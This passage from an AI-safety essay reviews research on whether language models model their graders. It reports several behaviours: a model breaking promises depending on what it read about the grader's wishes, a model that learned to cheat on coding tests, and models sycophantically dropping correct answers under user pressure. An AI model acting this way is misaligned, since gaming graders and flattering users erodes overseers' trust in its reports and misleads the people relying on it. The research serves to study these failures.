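After reading that the company's leadership wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. It broke its promise much less often after reading that the grader wanted honesty.

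The method passed some checks. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular party, the method usually identified that party. It did less well with the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests when trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. On one coding-style choice, that model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

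Plain error or a fixed habit can't easily explain these results, because the answers changed with what the model believed about the grader. But the results don't show that o3 simulates its grader in the sense that matters for the vault. A model can use double quotes because it remembers that the grader likes them, without working out what the grader would conclude about anything. The choice of quotation marks also has no true answer to report, and breaking a promise is an action rather than a report about the world.

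The trend also comes from a single training run, and an attempt to find the same effect in the open model Olmo 3 failed. Still, if training makes a model give more weight to its grader's preferences, it may also create an incentive to learn what the grader believes.

### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Models may also repeat a mistake because the user has stated it, which is called *sycophancy*. To separate this from ignorance, researchers can first ask the model a question neutrally, then apply pressure and check whether it contradicts itself. Researchers at Anthropic used this method, from the MASK benchmark, for part of a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. Some models changed their answers to suit the user, contradicting facts they had stated correctly before.

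Error is unlikely to explain such cases, because the model has already given the right answer. But the model needn't simulate the user. If the user has stated an opinion, the model can repeat it.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes an experiment in which a language model's answers depended on who evaluated them. The seven-billion-parameter model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. If the rewards for accepting were spread evenly over that range, accepting a wrong answer earned the same average reward as rejecting it. A model without information about the evaluator could therefore do as well by always agreeing as by checking the sums.

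Some models also saw a description of the evaluator's suggestibility during training. In the final test, they saw a description they had never seen in training, of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. Their average rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled ones. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. In three of the nine training runs, the model kept the habit of agreeing that it had before the experiment.

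The successful runs show that the model could check the sums and that its answers depended on the evaluator described. It might have been predicting what a strict evaluator would accept, or it might have learned a simpler rule, to agree less often when the number in the prompt is lower. Either way, the method suggests that a questioner simulator could be useful if asked to simulate someone who can't be fooled. For the vault, the model would have to extend what it learned from ordinary questioners to one who knows everything the predictor knows, which is much harder than extending a scale of suggestibility to zero.

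*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes a test to tell a simulation from a rule that merely gives the same answers. It applies to language models playing pupils with a particular misconception. Suppose a pupil adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, and so thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5. A good simulation should drop this answer when a teacher explains that mistake, but keep it when the feedback is about something else. The *Selective Flip Score* measures how much more often the model changes its answer after relevant feedback than after other feedback. A model that changes its answer after any correction gets a low score, even if its first answers closely resemble a pupil's.

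Developers could adapt this test to a reporter that answers "yes" whenever the green light is on. In some trials they would tell it that the labeller has learned the light is faulty, and in others that the labeller has learned something irrelevant. If its answer changed only in the first case, the reporter would probably be using a model of the labeller's beliefs.
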